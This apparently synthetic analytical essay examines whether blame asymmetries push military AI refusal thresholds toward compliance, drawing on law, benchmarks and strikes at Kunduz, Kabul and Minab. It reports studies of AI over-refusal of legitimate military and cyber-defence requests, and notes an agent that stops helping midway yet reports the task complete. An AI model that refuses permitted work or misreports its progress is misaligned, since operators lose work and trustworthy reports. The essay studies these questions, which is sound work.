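# Blame for wrongful compliance and wrongful refusal by military AI, and whether it shifts refusal thresholds toward compliance

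## Two ways a military AI can be wrong about an order, and the argument from blame

Armed forces now use large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that respond to requests in ordinary language. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, reported that the company's model, Claude, has helped the US Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025) with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Developers train such models to decline some requests. A model that can decline orders may carry out one it should have refused, or refuse one it should have carried out. One line of argument holds that these two mistakes attract different kinds of blame, and that the difference slowly pushes military systems toward refusing less.

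### The two errors

Wrongful compliance means that the system carries out or assists an order that it should have refused because the order was unlawful. Suppose an officer tells a targeting assistant, software that turns instructions into plans with aim points, weapons and timings, to prepare a strike on a working hospital that has no military use. The assistant wrongfully complies if it prepares the strike, because intentionally attacking such a hospital is a war crime under the *Rome Statute* (1998), the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court.

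Wrongful refusal means the system refuses or blocks a lawful order that it should have carried out. Suppose the officer instead names an ammunition store a few hundred metres from the hospital. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires an attacker to distinguish military objectives from civilians, keep expected civilian harm proportionate and take feasible precautions, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it. The officer's staff has done all this and picked a small weapon that should leave the hospital untouched. The assistant still blocks the request because it contains the word "hospital".

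Here, "order" means any instruction to the system, including a question whose answer would help an attack. Whether complying or refusing is wrongful depends on the lawfulness of the order, not the outcome, even when a lawful strike kills civilians or an unlawful one misses.

### The soldier's duty and the nuclear precedent

Human subordinates can make the same two mistakes. US service members must refuse orders that are clearly illegal or that they know to be illegal, according to the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, quoted in Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors*. The manual's example is an order to fire on shipwrecked people. Otherwise, subordinates may presume that an order is lawful and need not check it for doubtful points. International law also limits obedience as an excuse. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in the International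 Committee of the Red Cross's *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, a superior's order relieves a person of responsibility only if the person was legally bound to obey it, did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

The duty is narrower in practice than it sounds. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, notes that US military law does not exactly define an unlawful order. The criminal code for US forces punishes disobedience of lawful orders. Obeying an unlawful order is not itself an offence under the code, though a soldier who does so may still be held responsible for the resulting crime. Maurer thinks most problem orders are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. Because military law presumes that orders are lawful, soldiers who refuse do so at their own risk. They therefore have good reason to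 refuse only when almost certain that an order is unlawful. These rules apply to people and do not specify how sure a machine should be before refusing.

Planners of nuclear forces faced a related problem decades ago, which the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. As War on the Rocks explains, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a legal order. These demands conflict because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also stop an authorised one, for instance if a surprise attack cuts off the people who hold the code. In a passage reprinted as *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that political authorities had asked the US nuclear commands "to do the impossible". The parallel with AI is limited, because a code can settle whether a nuclear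 order is genuine, but a targeting assistant may receive a genuine order and still have to assess whether it is lawful.

### Where a refusal can sit

Developers can train a model to refuse. After the model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further on examples of requests to answer and requests to decline, which builds the tendency to refuse into its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They can also train a model to refuse less often. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises versions of Claude that "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

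Refusal can also come from a separate filter, often called a classifier or a runtime guardrail, which inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. Users may not notice the difference, but it matters to engineers because filters are much easier to change or remove than a model's own behaviour. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put military questions to 34 models and counted blank responses, which they attributed to filters, separately from written refusals. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8% of the questions and refused a further 33.5% in writing.

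A third place is the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It is the easiest to change because it is only text. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, put a standard safety instruction in the system prompt and found that most of the models they tested then explained their refusals of unlawful requests better.

Unlike all of these, contract terms bind the customer and don't change the software. A supplier may forbid a certain use in the contract while delivering a model that would perform it on request. If the customer breaks the term, the supplier has to find out and then complain, sue or end the contract. A model's refusal stops the request as soon as it is made, whatever the contract allows. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was over contract limits on two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully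 autonomous weapons. Anthropic described them as limits on "high-level usage areas" and denied wanting any part in operational decisions. Such a dispute is easily mistaken for one about a model that disobeys officers.

A contract can permit a request that the AI system still refuses. Under the contract described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", with some named limits, but the company keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and other technical controls around the model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US government agencies, tried to prevent such refusals in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft barred an AI system from refusing on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies",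 but explicitly did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier could therefore have dropped its policy, as required, and delivered a model that still refused because of its training. The second draft, in June 2026, left out the no-refusal requirement, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

### The refusal threshold

Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that an order is unlawful and refuses the order whenever *p* is above a refusal threshold *t*. Raising *t* makes the system comply more often, so it refuses fewer lawful orders and carries out more unlawful ones. Few real systems are this explicit. A filter often has a numerical cut-off, but for a trained model the threshold only describes how it behaves, and retraining or a new system prompt can shift it without anyone specifying a number.

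Improving the system's judgment is another matter. Here the estimates themselves get better, so that lawful orders receive lower values of *p* and unlawful ones higher values. Both errors can then fall together. Invented figures show why the two changes are easy to confuse. Imagine 1,000 orders, of which 20 are unlawful:

| Version of the system | Lawful orders refused (of 980) | Unlawful orders carried out (of 20) |
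|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 10% | 60 | 2 |
| Same judgment, threshold raised to 30% | 20 | 7 |
| Better judgment, threshold still 10% | 20 | 1 |

Testing these systems with only lawful orders would show the same improvement in both altered versions, from 60 wrongful refusals to 20. The increase in wrongful compliance in the middle row shows up only when the test includes unlawful orders.

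Most published tests have measured either wrongful refusal or wrongful compliance, but not both. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for a company that builds military language models, tested models on 221 legitimate questions written by US Army veterans. The 31 publicly available models answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of them. The veterans had picked questions likely to provoke a refusal, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The company then altered one of its own models to suppress refusals, and the share it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. Because the aim was to suppress refusals in general, the change more likely raised the model's threshold for refusing than improved its ability to tell lawful requests from unlawful ones, but a test with only lawful questions cannot confirm this.

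Mavi and colleagues tested eight models for the opposite error, wrongful compliance. All 322 prompts plainly violated humanitarian law, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. Prompts that used technical language or asked for computer code exposed more weaknesses.

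Some wrongful refusals look like failures of judgment. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions drawn from military doctrine, includes a "false refusal rate", the percentage of doctrinally valid questions that a model declines to answer. Two smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B, refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused. A higher refusal threshold would let such questions through, but it would also let through some unlawful requests. A model that interpreted the terms in context could answer the questions without a higher threshold.

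### The people around the system

The commander gives or approves the order and is legally responsible for it. The operator types the request into the system and is the first to see a refusal. In a small unit, one person may do both jobs. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that US policy requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to let both exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", on the principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The procurer is the official, or more often the office, that buys the system and writes its requirements. The developer is the company that trains the model and shapes when it refuses.

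Any of the four may influence the threshold. The developer's training sets the initial threshold. A procurer can demand a change or buy from someone else, and a commander's staff may be able to rewrite the system prompt. Much of what follows depends on which of them actually decides the threshold.

### The argument from blame

In this argument, blame means that others criticize or penalize a party for an outcome, whether or not that party is legally liable. The argument has five premises.

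1. Wrongful compliance leaves visible harm, such as bodies and a ruined building, which investigators and reporters can examine. Wrongful refusal leaves only a counterfactual loss: what the refused order would have gained or saved, which people have to infer because it did not happen.
2. When a system wrongfully complies, people blame the commander, who gave or approved the order.
3. When a system wrongfully refuses, people blame the system or its developer. The loss may be invisible, but the refusal is there on the operator's screen.
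4. Whoever sets the refusal threshold therefore gains by raising it.
5. Small increases accumulate, because each one seems harmless.

The conclusion is a drift toward compliance, a series of changes that raise the threshold without anyone deciding openly on the total change.

A short calculation makes the fourth premise more exact. Let *C* be the loss from a wrongful compliance and *R* the loss from a wrongful refusal. If an order has probability *p* of being unlawful, complying has an expected loss of *pC* and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusing has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *C*), so that fraction is the best threshold. If a wrongful compliance is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 10%. If it is only two and a third times as bad, the threshold is 30%.

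The argument from blame depends on whose losses are used to set the threshold. If the developer sets it and commanders absorb the blame for unlawful strikes, the developer loses less from wrongful compliance, so its *C* shrinks. If customers blame the developer for refusals, its *R* grows. Both changes raise the threshold, even though the harm to the people being bombed is the same. If a commander who expects to stand trial set the threshold instead, the same formula would give a low one. The fourth premise therefore holds only if whoever sets the threshold is largely sheltered from the commander's losses.

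The fifth premise concerns change over time. A single move from 10% to 30% would probably need a meeting and a signature, but engineers might treat ten moves of two points each as maintenance, particularly if they compare each new version only with the one before it. Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" may describe this. It refers to a group coming to accept departures from its own safety standard because earlier ones caused no disaster. In the invented figures above, the whole rise leads the AI to carry out five more unlawful orders per thousand. Each of the ten steps therefore adds an average of half an order per thousand, which a test of a few hundred orders would probably miss.

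## What each kind of error leaves behind to be seen

The argument from blame starts from the idea that wrongful compliance leaves visible harm, while wrongful refusal leaves only a counterfactual loss. This contrast looks weaker once we distinguish between noticing the event, noticing the harm, and tracing the harm back to the error. Operators notice a refusal long before anyone notices a wrongful compliance, and armed forces miss much of the harm that their own strikes cause.

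In the example of the hospital and the ammunition store, the operator knows within seconds when the assistant blocks the lawful strike on the store. The resulting harm is harder to see. A soldier might die a week later from a shell kept in that store, and even an officer who knew where the shell came from could hardly prove that the strike would have destroyed it. When the assistant prepares the unlawful strike on the hospital, the operator sees a finished plan that looks like any other. The harm happens later and somewhere else, so someone has to find it, and then someone has to establish that the order was unlawful, since a lawful strike can leave the same damage.

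Some wrongful compliance leaves no visible damage. If an assistant unlawfully searches private messages on an officer's instruction, the people it harms may never find out.

### What operators see in 10,000 orders

The operators' view is even more lopsided when unlawful orders are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 orders are unlawful, and that a system refuses 90% of these and wrongly refuses 5% of the lawful ones. Its developer then retunes it to refuse 70% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be similar wherever unlawful orders are rare.

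| | Original | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders refused (of 100) | 90 | 70 |
| Unlawful orders carried out (of 100) | 10 | 30 |
| Lawful orders refused (of 9,900) | 495 | 99 |
| All refusals | 585 | 169 |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | 85% | 59% |

About 85% of the refusals that operators see from the original system are mistakes, although it judges 95% of lawful orders correctly. Lawful orders outnumber unlawful ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of lawful orders it wrongly refuses outnumber the 90% of unlawful orders it correctly refuses. If 1,000 of the orders were unlawful instead of 100, the same system would make 450 wrongful refusals and 900 correct ones, and only a third of its refusals would be mistakes. Operators might think even worse of the system than the 85% would justify, because officers usually believe their orders are lawful and will complain about some of the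 90 correct refusals too.

After the retuning, wrongful refusals fall by four fifths and complaints drop sharply. Unlawful acts triple, from 10 to 30, but they are scattered among more than 9,800 orders the system carried out. An audit of 100 of those orders, picked at random, would probably find no unlawful ones with either system. The chance of including at least one is about 10% for the original system and about 26% for the retuned one.

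The retuning might still be right. It avoids 396 wrongful refusals and adds 20 wrongful compliances, so it lowers the total loss if a wrongful compliance is less than about 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Reasonable people could disagree about that ratio, and it would differ between a strike and a request for a map. But complaints reflect only the drop in wrongful refusals, so a developer who judged the change by complaints would call it a success whatever the ratio.

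### Feedback on one side only

In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, the computer scientists Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) described a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out whether it was right only when it accepts. An example is someone sorting apples who has to bite into an apple to learn whether it is rotten. Biting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the sorter only finds out about the first. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give spam filters as an everyday case. Users often don't check the messages marked as spam, so the filter gets feedback mainly on the messages it lets through.

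How much this matters depends on which kind of apple is rare. Suppose only one variety is good and the sorter doesn't know which. With full feedback, one mistake is enough to identify it. If the sorter learns only by tasting, discarding everything would teach them nothing, so they have to keep tasting apples that are probably rotten, and the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of apples. If only one variety is rotten, the sorter can taste everything and identify that variety from one bad bite.

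Helmbold and colleagues also put a general limit on the damage, which Raman and colleagues restate. Take a learner that, with full feedback, would wrongly accept at most *M*₊ items and wrongly reject at most *M*₋. A version of it that learns only from the items it accepts can keep its expected mistakes over *T* items to

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

If both limits are 10 and there are 10,000 items, the learner with full feedback makes at most 20 mistakes. For the learner without full feedback, the formula gives an upper bound of about 640 mistakes on average.

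For a military AI, carrying out an order corresponds to tasting the apple and refusing corresponds to discarding it. This supports the claim that wrongful refusals leave a loss nobody sees, but it is also a problem for the argument from blame. A developer who learned only from the consequences of carrying out orders would hear about some unlawful strikes and never about what the refused orders would have achieved. That should lead it to make its systems refuse more, whereas the argument from blame predicts a drift toward compliance.

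Complaints from operators have the reverse bias, because operators complain about refusals but not about orders the AI carries out, whether or not those orders were lawful. One-sided feedback therefore raises the refusal threshold only if whoever sets it hears more from operators than from people who investigate harm. The comparison with apples also overstates what investigators can learn, because carrying out an order doesn't settle whether it was lawful the way biting an apple settles whether it is rotten.

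The same gap distorts measurements of how well a system works. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) use bail as an example in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Because the judge chose whom to release, those defendants are not a random sample, and a program that predicts their behaviour well may do badly on the defendants who stayed in jail. Doctors have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can go wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive examination. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty, which is that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to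 improve.

### What override records leave out

When a human overrides a refusal and carries out the order, the order has consequences, and a lawyer can then check whether the refusal was wrongful. Overrides therefore close part of the gap in evidence between wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance. Military override logs would be the most natural evidence to use in discussing the refusal threshold, but they would be a biased sample because people override only where they already disagree with the system.

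The retuned system refused 169 orders, 99 of them wrongfully. If officers overrode the 60 refusals they felt surest were wrong, and 57 of those orders were lawful, someone reading only the override log might conclude that 95% of refusals are mistakes. The true share is 59%, and 67 of the 109 refusals that nobody overrode were correct. The 95% figure also assumes that someone checked each overridden order afterwards. Without that check, the log only records 60 occasions when an officer thought the system was wrong, including three when the officer then carried out an unlawful order.

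Statisticians can often correct for a skewed sample if every kind of case had some chance of entering it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this condition rarely holds when people do the selecting, because cases they find very easy to place in the class whose outcomes go unobserved never enter the data. If every officer in a unit wrongly believed that the law forbids any strike near a hospital, they would accept all of the system's refusals of such strikes, and the log would contain no sign that some of those refusals were mistakes. The officers' shared error would hide wrongful refusals, so override data can mislead in either direction.

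The officer may also know things that aren't in the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem for decision makers such as judges, who see more than the recorded facts. An officer might override a refusal because a patrol has just radioed that a building is empty. An analyst who sees only the typed request might conclude that similar refused requests were also lawful, even though no patrol had checked those buildings.

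Operators can also get around a wrongful refusal without overriding it, by rewording the request or doing the work by hand, and the override log then misses an error that delayed them. The log's largest omission, though, is wrongful compliance. The retuned system carried out 30 unlawful orders without refusing, so operators had nothing to override. No matter how carefully an analyst corrects the log, it can provide evidence for raising the threshold or leaving it alone, but it cannot reveal the unlawful orders that the system carried out.

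### Civilian deaths that official counts miss

The record of US air strikes suggests that harm from wrongful compliance can go unnoticed even when it leaves physical evidence such as bodies and ruined buildings. The record is indirect evidence, because it concerns human decisions, and many of the strikes that killed civilians may have been lawful. It can still show how well a large military notices harm after the fact.

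Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, drew on 1,311 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, which The New York Times obtained through records requests and lawsuits. The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in the campaign against the Islamic State in those countries. Times reporters visited a sample of sites and found hundreds of deaths that official counts had left out. In July 2016, for example, US forces bombed what they took to be three staging areas near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. After reports of civilian deaths appeared online, a military investigation concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died. The Times later found that the targets were houses where villagers had taken shelter, and that more than 120 villagers had died.

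The military undercounted harm partly because of how it looked for it. Most reviews began when an outside source, such as a news outlet or a charity, alleged that civilians had died. Strikes that drew no allegations therefore tended to go unreviewed, which is another instance of the selective labels problem. Reviewers regularly dismissed allegations because video showed no bodies in the rubble, though the footage was often too short to establish whether civilians had died. They interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

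Even when the military accepted that civilians had died, it often failed to trace the deaths to an error. Its records listed misidentification, or troops mistaking civilians for fighters, as a factor in 4% of cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differ. But a missed wrongful compliance would look much like a missed misidentification, in that reviewers would know people had died but attribute the deaths to something other than a bad decision.

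Other comparisons give similar results. In earlier work, Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. Khan told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that this was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. The Intercept (2021) reported that Airwars, a British monitoring group, conservatively counted 102 civilian deaths from US attacks in 2020, almost five times the official number.

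In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), the Department of War accepted that three strikes in Yemen had killed 153 civilians in 2025. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents. The two counts nearly agree on individual strikes. For an attack on the port of Ras Isa, the department accepted 80 deaths and Airwars counted at least 84. For a strike in Sanaa, the official figure of five was higher than Airwars' first estimate of three or four. The gap seems to come mainly from incidents that the department has not accepted, and it was still assessing another 15. Airwars had referred all three accepted strikes to the military. The department can evidently count the dead fairly well once it investigates a strike, even without visiting the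 site, but it relies on outsiders to identify which strikes to investigate.

Investigations can also take years. The same annual report acknowledged, for the first time, eight civilian deaths in a raid in Iraq in January 2018. A developer that changed its model every few months would have replaced it many times before such a finding was published.

How much civilian harm a military notices also depends on how much it spends looking for it. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that parts of the department had ended funding for a data platform on civilian harm, on track for first use in October 2025, and had lost or reassigned many of the staff working on the subject. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*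 (2026). In May 2026 the admiral in charge of US forces in the Middle East knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran, although Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents there. The military, which gives the orders and buys the AI systems, was losing its own means of detecting harm that outside observers could still find.

### Refusals whose cost is plain

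Wrongful refusals can also leave a visible loss. If a ship's defensive system refuses to fire at an incoming missile, the missile hits within seconds and the crew suffers the harm. Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark in 1987 and its defences did not fire, though people, not an AI, were in charge of them. The counterfactual in such a case is simple and fairly convincing, because stopping the missile would have prevented the damage. Investigators would still have to distinguish a refusal from a sensor fault or a system that nobody had switched on, but they would start with a damaged ship and the names of the dead. Armed forces also count their own dead far more carefully than they count foreign civilians.

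The claim about invisible losses therefore fits attacks better than defence. Any benefit from striking an ammunition store would come only after a long series of events, so the loss is hard to see when a system refuses to help, but the harm from refusing to stop a missile follows directly. A military that used the same model for both tasks might see the harm from refusals clearly in defence and hardly at all in attacks.

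Computer defence lies somewhere in between, and researchers have counted wrongful refusals there directly. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests to language models from a US competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all of this work, so the researchers could count every refusal as wrongful. In a real operation, someone would have to investigate case by case whether the requests were legitimate.

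The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The differences between tasks are more informative. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system, which means closing its weak points, and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. Defenders have to discuss attacks in the same words that attackers use, and the models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

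Telling the models that the work was authorised made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the same requests and left the technical task unchanged, refusals fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers use them too. A model might also be more likely to refuse an officer who typed that a military lawyer had approved a strike.

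These rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to". When three of them read 200 responses by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the search had flagged 50%. That sample evidently contained far more refusals than the whole set, so there is no simple way to correct the 12.2%. Like the military refusal benchmarks, the study did not measure wrongful compliance.

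Campbell and colleagues counted the refusals but did not establish how much they hurt the teams' performance, even though every refusal was known to be a mistake and the competition was scored. They describe a method for comparing each team's refusal rate with its score, but they report no result from it.

The students could at least see each refusal and try again. The operator of an AI agent may not get that chance, because the agent works through a series of steps without a person watching each one. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent whose model refuses to help partway through securing a computer could leave the computer exposed and still report the task as complete. The operator might then learn of the refusal and the exposure only after an intruder had got in.

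## Who is blamed when an unlawful or mistaken strike goes ahead

According to the argument from blame, the commander faces consequences if investigators do find the dead and trace the deaths to a bad decision. But critics can blame an officer whom no court could convict, and an army can discipline an officer over a strike that it considers lawful. Blame, legal liability and punishment therefore don't always occur together, and a commander who expects a week of bad press will want a different refusal threshold from one who expects prison.

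A commander who orders a war crime is liable for giving the order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders who gave no such order can also be liable. Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or refer them for investigation. The doctrine is hard to apply to AI because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. The United States is not a party to the statute, and its military code has no separate offence of command responsibility. US prosecutors could charge a careless commander with dereliction of duty, a lesser offence for which negligence is enough.

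Criminal blame for mistaken strikes is also hard to assign because most war crimes require intent. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. The US military has taken a narrower view of its own strikes.

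### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship fired on a hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. According to the investigation US Central Command published in April 2016, the crew had meant to hit a government building that the Taliban had seized. Their aircraft had left its planned path to avoid a possible missile, so when they entered the building's coordinates, the targeting system pointed at an open field. They looked for a building that matched a spoken description of the target and chose the hospital. Once the aircraft was back on its planned path, the system pointed at the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description. About a minute before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where staff had a list of protected sites but did not notice that the coordinates were on it.

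The investigators concluded that US personnel had broken both their rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They did not call the strike a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command, announced measures against 16 people, one of them a general. These ranged from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command. The military did not name the 16 and prosecuted none of them. Médecins Sans Frontières said the measures were too light given the deaths and the loss of the hospital, though a reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion.

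The penalties were even lighter after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, on 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal. Analysts had followed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for hours and decided that his car carried a bomb. The military defended the strike until reporters showed who he was. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, then told the press that he was fully responsible. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked McKenzie and the head of special operations to recommend any discipline. They recommended none, and Austin agreed.

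Both strikes attracted far more attention than most, and a strike that no outsider investigates seems even less likely to end anyone's career. The confidential casualty assessments from Iraq and Syria that Khan obtained are consistent with this, since none included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iranian officials count at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The local prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead, although news reports often call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

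The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Its building had been inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's study of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times. US targeting data still listed it as part of the base. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, that an analyst had questioned this as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating the target. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* is more damaging for the commanders. It cites CNN sources who said that databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway for the sake of "expediency".

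The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command kept them. A US official told Cohen that the delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years. Other sources described damage control and said that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which normally studies all the intelligence after a notable strike, had not been asked to do so by early July. That agency's director had lost his job after its analysts contradicted President Trump's account of earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. If officers connect his dismissal with the analysis, they may conclude that reporting bad news about a strike would hurt their careers more than the strike itself would.

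In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, both at Minab and in a strike the same day in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) reports that the investigators rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. That finding is compatible with the reports of stale data, because a crew can deliberately aim at a building and be wrong about what it is. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators considered the US forces reckless, so the dispute over recklessness and intent could decide whether anyone is liable. The State Department told Yeung that the report was not credible.

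By mid-October the US government had neither admitted to the strike nor announced any punishment. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the military's own report until after the 3 November elections. Hegseth has faced some political consequences. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach him that cites Minab, and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes an attempt to cut off his travel money. Both moves target the head of the department that also buys the AI systems. If they succeeded, the consequences of an unlawful strike would reach the procurer as well as the commander.

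### How much of Minab was AI's doing

Many critics immediately suspected AI. The Pentagon was in a public quarrel with Anthropic, and US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that draws on Anthropic's Claude. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors in the campaign generally.

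*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different account, drawn from former officers and people familiar with the bombing. They said the base was a fixed target on a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed both changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti suggests that an internet search could have prevented the strike, and that AI would have been less likely to make this error.

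Later reporting makes that account look too simple. The unreleased military report lists overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to DeCamp's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A finding from the completed inquiry should count for more than anonymous remarks made in March, but the public has it only secondhand and without details. "Overreliance" could mean that a program suggested the school as a target, or that staff trusted a summary and skipped a check. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that the school was among them.

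At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that AI probably contributed to the error in some way the Pentagon has not disclosed. No published account shows that a model chose the school, or that anyone asked a model whether the strike was lawful. Minab is therefore weak evidence about wrongful compliance by an AI system, but good evidence about what happens to commanders. The reported database warnings are the closest thing to a refusal in this case, and commanders could ignore them.

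Blame has shifted since March. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools were at fault, and noted that Claude does not directly create targets. Futurism points out that officials told the paper the mistake was human error, whatever the inquiry found about AI. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the organization's Sarah Yager said that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake" and called for accountability within the military. The lawmakers also addressed their demands to the Pentagon. Anthropic and Palantir appear in this coverage mainly as suppliers of tools that the military may have trusted too much, while the military and Hegseth have received sharper criticism.

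### Two theories of where the blame goes

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the public and the authorities may blame the nearest human, even though that person had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over from an autopilot.

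The case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits the pattern well. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But according to Albergotti, the crash also led to the end of Uber's self-driving programme.

If Elish is right, premise 2 of the argument from blame is wrong about who gets blamed. The human nearest to a targeting assistant is usually the operator or a junior analyst, who may take the blame in place of a commander as well as a machine. At Kunduz, some of the errors began with a failed data link that kept information from the crew, but the military disciplined people rather than suppliers. The officials who called Minab human error before the inquiry was over also protected the technology from blame, whether or not they meant to.

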